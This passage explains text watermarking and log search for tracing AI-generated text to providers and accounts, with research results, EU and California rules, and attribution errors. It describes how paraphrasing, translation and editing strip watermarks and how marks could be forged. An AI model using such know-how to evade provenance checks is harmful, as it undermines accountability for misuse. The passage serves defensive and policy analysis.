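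Editing removes the mark from more words than the editor changes, because each word's list or number also depends on the words before it. If a rewrite replaces one word in ten at random, about 81% of the words still carry usable evidence when each choice depended on one previous word, and about 59% when it depended on four. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) finds that shorter windows, which use fewer previous words, are more robust. Longer windows make it harder for outsiders to work out the lists.

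In recent tests on 400-token texts, textGrain's detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter. The United Nations University describes a 2025 technique that removed most of the watermark under several schemes while keeping the text's meaning. Translation usually destroys a watermark too, because it changes every word.

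*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, gives a general reason to expect such results. It calls a watermark "strong" if nobody can remove it without making the text noticeably worse, and proves that no strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold. The first is that the person removing the watermark can judge whether a changed text still answers the prompt well. The second is that they can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes could turn the text into almost any other good answer. They do not need to know the watermark's key or method.

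Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary prose, and become more so as freely available models get better at judging and editing text. They are less plausible for a text that has only a few good versions, but such a text is also hard to watermark. The proof does not rule out "weak" watermarks, which survive particular kinds of editing. Removal also takes effort, and many people will paste an answer without changing it. A watermark is therefore much more likely to catch a careless user than an organised influence operation.

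### Forged, misleading and missing marks

Someone might forge a watermark to make a person's own writing look machine-made, or to blame a provider for text its model didn't write. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that someone who collects enough marked text, or gets enough answers from a detector, could work out some of the lists. Providers can reduce this risk by limiting access to the detector, but then most people who come across a suspicious text can't check it.

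A genuine watermark can also be misleading. If a journalist writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose the English words. Someone may also reverse the meaning of a marked text by changing a few words, and a more robust watermark is more likely to survive the change. Anthropic says a detected watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Its watermark doesn't identify the user either, though a provider could in principle do this by giving each account its own key.

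The absence of a mark shows even less about where a text came from, because the writer may be a person, a model that doesn't mark its output, or a model from another company whose key the detector lacks. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can also leave the watermark out, since they control the software that selects the words. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proposes building the mark into the published weights, but a developer would have to do this before release, and models already downloaded would stay unmarked.

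Watermarks may be more useful against distillation, because a model trained on marked answers can inherit a detectable trace of the mark. That trace would give a provider evidence about what a competitor trained on, which account records alone can't supply.

### Who marks text now

Google has watermarked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024, the first large-scale use of a text watermark. According to an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, OpenAI had debated a watermark internally for two years and had had one ready for about a year, but had not released it.

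OpenAI is introducing its textGrain watermark in stages. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. API customers anywhere in the world can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide with a version of SynthID-Text, because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now covers models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including those that customers reach through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. On some older models, certain settings can leave the text without a reliable mark. Regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some businesses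 can apply to use the detector.

### What the law requires

The companies' timing follows Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Digital Omnibus, a wider amendment to the Act, created that grace period, which Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes as the amendment's only extension under Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

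The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. About 190 organisations have signed it. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the part for providers.

For most content, the code requires both signed metadata attached to the file and a hidden watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata, and texts under 200 tokens need no mark, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, so many phishing emails and most social media posts are exempt.

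Signatories must also offer a free detector, though for text they may restrict it to verified experts because the results are less reliable. Signatories must delete any submitted text immediately after checking it. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service. This would help someone who has a suspicious text but doesn't know which company's key to try.

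Readers won't see these marks. Under Article 50(4), whoever publishes AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest must also add a visible label. Text is exempt if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which the state had postponed, also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. Its duties cover images, video and audio but not text, according to the National Law Review. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the definition of a covered system includes systems that generate text, so a company may fall under the act without having to mark its chatbot's answers.

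California requires the hidden disclosure to include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, where feasible. The EU's guidelines instead advise against processing information about the person who created the content, because the marking duty concerns only whether the content is artificial. A provider that marks text in Europe can therefore comply without giving investigators a way to trace the text to an account.

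## Tracing text to an account: watermarks and log search compared

In tracing, a provider starts with a text found elsewhere and tries to establish where it came from, whereas in monitoring it starts with usage and looks for misuse. For example, if someone falls for the fraudster's payroll email, their employer might send the provider a copy. The employer already knows that the email is harmful, which a watermark could not have shown, because the payroll clerk's email would carry the same mark.

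Tracing also avoids much of the base-rate problem. Suppose people send a provider 1,000 suspicious texts, and its model wrote 100 of them. A search that recognises 80% of the model's texts and wrongly matches 1% of the others would return 80 correct matches and 9 false ones, a precision of about 90%. With the same error rates, a monitor would have a precision below 0.1% on traffic where 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful. But tracing can't begin until a text has surfaced, which is often after the harm.

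### Some model, this provider, this account

Attribution of a text has three levels, and each needs different evidence:

| Level | What it needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI model wrote the text | Statistical signs of machine writing | A label or a closer look |
| This provider's model wrote it | The provider's watermark key or its stored answers | A report to the right company |
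| This account generated it | A key or code for each account, or stored answers linked to accounts | An investigation, and perhaps a ban |

Statistical signs of machine writing are weak evidence. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested detectors that rely on such signs, each set to flag 1% of human-written text (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). One of them, DetectGPT, recognised 70.3% of passages by the small model GPT-2 XL but only 14.3% of those by the larger OPT-13B. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. Newer detectors may do better, but even a correct result wouldn't show the employer which company to contact.

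An ordinary watermark uses the same key for every account, so it can identify the provider but not the user. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot running romance scams to explain why that may not be enough. The victims won't check for watermarks, and if a messaging service bans the chatbot, the scammer will just move to another. To cut off the scammer's access to the model, the provider has to know which account is generating the messages.

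### A key for every account

The simplest solution is to give each account its own watermark key and test a suspicious text against all of them. The number of tests then becomes a problem. In the earlier green-list example, an unmarked 200-token text had about a 1 in 2 million chance of containing 80 green tokens. A provider with 100 million account keys would therefore expect

100,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 50

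false matches. Even if the right account also matched, it would be one of about 51 candidates. Using the exact probability of 1 in 450,000 instead of the bell-curve estimate, there would be more than 200.

Under the Bonferroni correction described earlier, a provider that wanted to keep the chance of any false match at 1% could accept a key only if the probability of a coincidental match was at most 1 in 10 billion. A text with 40% green tokens would need to be about 380 tokens long to meet that threshold, and phishing emails often have fewer than 100 tokens.

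In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) measured how tracing gets harder as the number of users grows. They simulated 1,000 users, each with 100 marked texts averaging 149 tokens, and added unused keys to represent a larger service. With an overall false positive rate of 1 in a million, a green-list watermark traced 69% of texts among 10 users, 55% among 10,000 and about half among 100,000. The threshold was so strict that no marked text was traced to the wrong user. These results are for unedited texts.

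Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, show that if a provider also uses account keys to check whether its model wrote a text at all, each additional account makes it more likely that human writing will match some key and be wrongly flagged. They suggest using some tokens for a mark that all accounts share and the rest for the account's own mark. The provider tests for the shared mark only once per text, so that test's false positive rate doesn't depend on the number of accounts.

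### Writing an account number into the text

A provider can encode an account number in the text instead of testing 100 million keys. Twenty-seven binary digits, or bits, are enough for 134 million accounts. In Cohen and colleagues' design, each position in the number has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For each position, the system marks the text with the key that matches the account's bit, so the detector checks only 54 keys to read the whole number.

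This makes the search much faster, but the text must contain enough evidence to recover all 27 bits. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, the provider can recognize a short passage as its own but needs a longer one to identify the account.

Several people might also combine text from their accounts, which could scramble the number. Cohen and colleagues address this with fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace leaked preview copies. If the number of participants stays within a chosen maximum, the code identifies at least one of them and no innocent user. The amount of text needed grows slightly faster than the square of that maximum.

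More recent designs need less text. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) replaces each identifier with a longer code, then matches the code read from a text to the closest one on a secret list. This method recovered identifiers of 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200-token texts. Twenty-four bits would cover about 17 million accounts.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested identifiers of up to 64 bits in answers of 250 to 350 tokens. Each token gives a little evidence about every bit, and the detector decides each bit by majority vote. This worked better than most earlier methods, but editing remained a serious problem. After a program deleted 10% of the words, the detector still read about 71% of the bits in a 32-bit identifier correctly but almost never recovered the whole identifier. If the errors were independent, the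 chance of getting all 32 bits right would be 0.707³², or about 1 in 66,000.

Gloaguen and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for testing their detectors only on marked text. A detector that always returns an identifier will return one for human writing too. If 100 million accounts had random 32-bit identifiers, about one unmarked text in 43 would be matched to a real customer's account. Adding ten check bits would reject all but about one in 1,000 of these random results, but the text would then have to carry 42 bits.

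### Searching the provider's logs

In log search, the provider compares a suspicious text with the answers it has stored. The logs show which account received each answer, so a match can identify the account even if the text has no watermark.

An exact copy of a stored answer is easy to find. For reworded text, Krishna and colleagues compared the embedding of the suspicious text with that of every stored answer and looked for the closest match. They also tried BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. BM25 worked better, probably because rewording tends to leave names and technical terms in place.

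With 15 million stored answers and a false positive rate of 1%, log search using BM25 found 97.3% of reworded book-style passages and 80.4% of reworded Wikipedia-style ones. In a smaller test with 3,000 stored answers, heavy rewording cut a watermark's detection rate from 100% to 55.8%, while log search still found 97.8%. Log search did much worse on short texts, finding fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when given only the first 20 tokens. Its results levelled off at about 50 tokens.

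Errors grow with the size of the database, as they do with the number of account keys. The Wikipedia result was 90.0% with 1 million stored answers but fell to 80.4% with 15 million, because the researchers had to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 1%. If the invented provider stored one answer from each of its 10 million daily conversations for 30 days, it would have 300 million, 20 times as many as in the largest test. If the threshold stayed the same and coincidental matches were independent, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 18%. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only the period when the text was probably written. If the employer could narrow the fraudster's email to a three-day period, the rate would be about 2%.

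*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, compared the two methods on passages of about 1,000 tokens. Log search did at least as well as the watermark after a program reworded the text. The watermark did better when only 10% or 25% of a document came from the model and a person had written the rest. The human writing made the document less similar to the stored answer, while the watermark detector could look for a marked stretch. A provider could search its logs for each passage separately, but that would require more searches and create more chances of a false match.

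Repeated rewriting can also defeat log search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a 75% drop in log search's detection accuracy, though it was unclear whether the rewritten texts kept their original meaning.

These experiments test whether a model wrote a text, which is easier than finding the right account. If a thousand students ask for an essay on the same novel, many of the answers will be similar. A reworded essay might then match several accounts, and the closest match might be the wrong account.

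### Six tweets from one prompt

OpenAI matched public posts to a ChatGPT account while investigating an operation it called "Fish Food". The operation involved ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. None of the X accounts had a declared connection to Rybar.

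The investigators started from the ChatGPT account and found the public posts, but the search could also have run the other way. If an outside researcher had sent one of the tweets to OpenAI, a log search could have found the account that generated it, and that account's history would have contained the other five. One short tweet might match a log entry by coincidence, but six tweets are very unlikely to all match outputs from the same prompt by chance. A watermark would have helped little because the tweets were so short.

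The matches don't show who ran the six X accounts. OpenAI couldn't establish how the tweets got from ChatGPT to X, and some of the accounts also seem to have posted text that its models didn't generate.

### Who can order a search

Outsiders need a provider's cooperation or a legal order to have its logs searched. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, discusses what a journalist described as the first known US federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator of websites hosting child sexual abuse material had described specific ChatGPT prompts and parts of the answers. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the request a reverse search, because investigators started with the prompts and were looking for an unknown user.

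A request to search logs for the account that produced a text doesn't fit the usual procedure well. OpenAI's *law enforcement policy* (2025) requires requests to contain enough information to identify the account unambiguously. An investigator who has only a common phishing email may not have enough to do this. Searching for the email's text could also return conversations of people unconnected to the crime.

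### Where each method works

| | Watermark | Log search |
|---|---|---|
| Light editing | Weakens a provider-wide mark and usually destroys an account identifier | Usually still finds the answer |
| Stored text | Not needed | Needed, and only covers the period the provider keeps |
| Privacy | An account mark can make anonymous writing traceable | The provider has to keep everyone's answers |
| Forgery | Possible if someone learns enough about the mark | Harder because the logs are private, but they can include text the user wrote |
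| Who can check | Anyone with access to the detector; linking an identifier to a person needs the provider's records | The provider |
| Code | Often weak because there are fewer ways to write it | Good for unusual code, poor for standard code |
| Private messages | Works only if someone shares the message | Works only if someone shares the message |
| Agent actions that leave no published text | No use | May work if a victim's records contain commands or addresses that match stored tool calls |

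An account watermark could work for customers whose text the provider doesn't store, because it needs no log of sensitive conversations. *SAEMark* (2025) proposes one such method, which generates several answers and chooses one that fits the user's code. Generating the extra answers takes more computing, and the method doesn't guarantee protection against forgery if someone learns the keys.

Fu and Russell argue that account watermarks, if users know about them, could let providers shut down spammers without monitoring every request. This may work for spam, which many people receive and can report. Watermarks would do little to stop someone who asks for help with a weapon and never publishes the answer, or an agent that breaks into a network. In those cases, the provider still has to examine usage.

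Fu and Russell also acknowledge a privacy risk. An account mark could identify someone who asked a model to rephrase a complaint so that nobody would recognise their writing style. *PURA* (2026), which proposes another watermark of this kind, warns of surveillance and censorship and recommends that marks contain no personal information by default. A random account number would meet that recommendation, but the provider could still use it to look up the customer.

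### From one text to the rest of the operation

When a text is long enough, a watermark can show which provider to contact, and that provider can search its logs for the account. The EU's code of practice combines the two methods in a similar way. The law firm Freshfields says the code makes logging an optional addition to watermarks. Another firm, PLMJ, says it treats logs as better suited to text than to sound or images, but not sufficient by themselves.

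The payroll email is probably too short for a watermark to be detected reliably, but a log search might find both the clerk's account and the account used to request the same email in forty employers' names. Investigators would see from the accounts' histories which one to pursue, and could then look for linked accounts and warn the other employers.

The provider would have had to pick out the fraudster's account among millions to catch it through monitoring. Tracing starts with evidence of harm and can reveal accounts that monitoring missed.

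### When neither method finds the source

Neither method can trace text from another company's model or from a model running on someone's own computer, and enough rewriting can defeat both. The posts that OpenAI linked to the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently didn't come from its models, so OpenAI couldn't have used its logs or a watermark to trace them to the ChatGPT user.

### Blaming the wrong person

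Even a correct match identifies only the account that received the text. The account may belong to someone whose API key was stolen, or a fraudster may have copied an email that the account holder had posted online as a template.

A match may also be text that the account's owner wrote. If a journalist asks a model to correct an article's spelling, the provider's logs will contain a nearly identical copy, and someone searching them later could mistake it for the model's own work. Comparing the answer with the journalist's prompt would reveal the mistake. A model can also reproduce a famous speech from memory, so Krishna and colleagues suggest checking matches against the model's training data.

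A watermark could in principle distinguish some of these cases. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) considers giving one user separate keys for polishing a draft and for writing a text from scratch. That could help the journalist, but each extra key would increase the chance that unmarked text matches one by coincidence.

Someone may also fabricate evidence. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) shows that people can produce text that detectors wrongly attribute to a model. If the mark identifies an account, a forgery could get a customer banned or visited by the police.

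*PURA* advises against punishing anyone based on a watermark alone, and the same caution applies to log matches. Before acting, a provider should check whether the account generated the text before it appeared in public, whether the rest of the account's activity fits the suspected misuse, and whether someone else could have been using the account.
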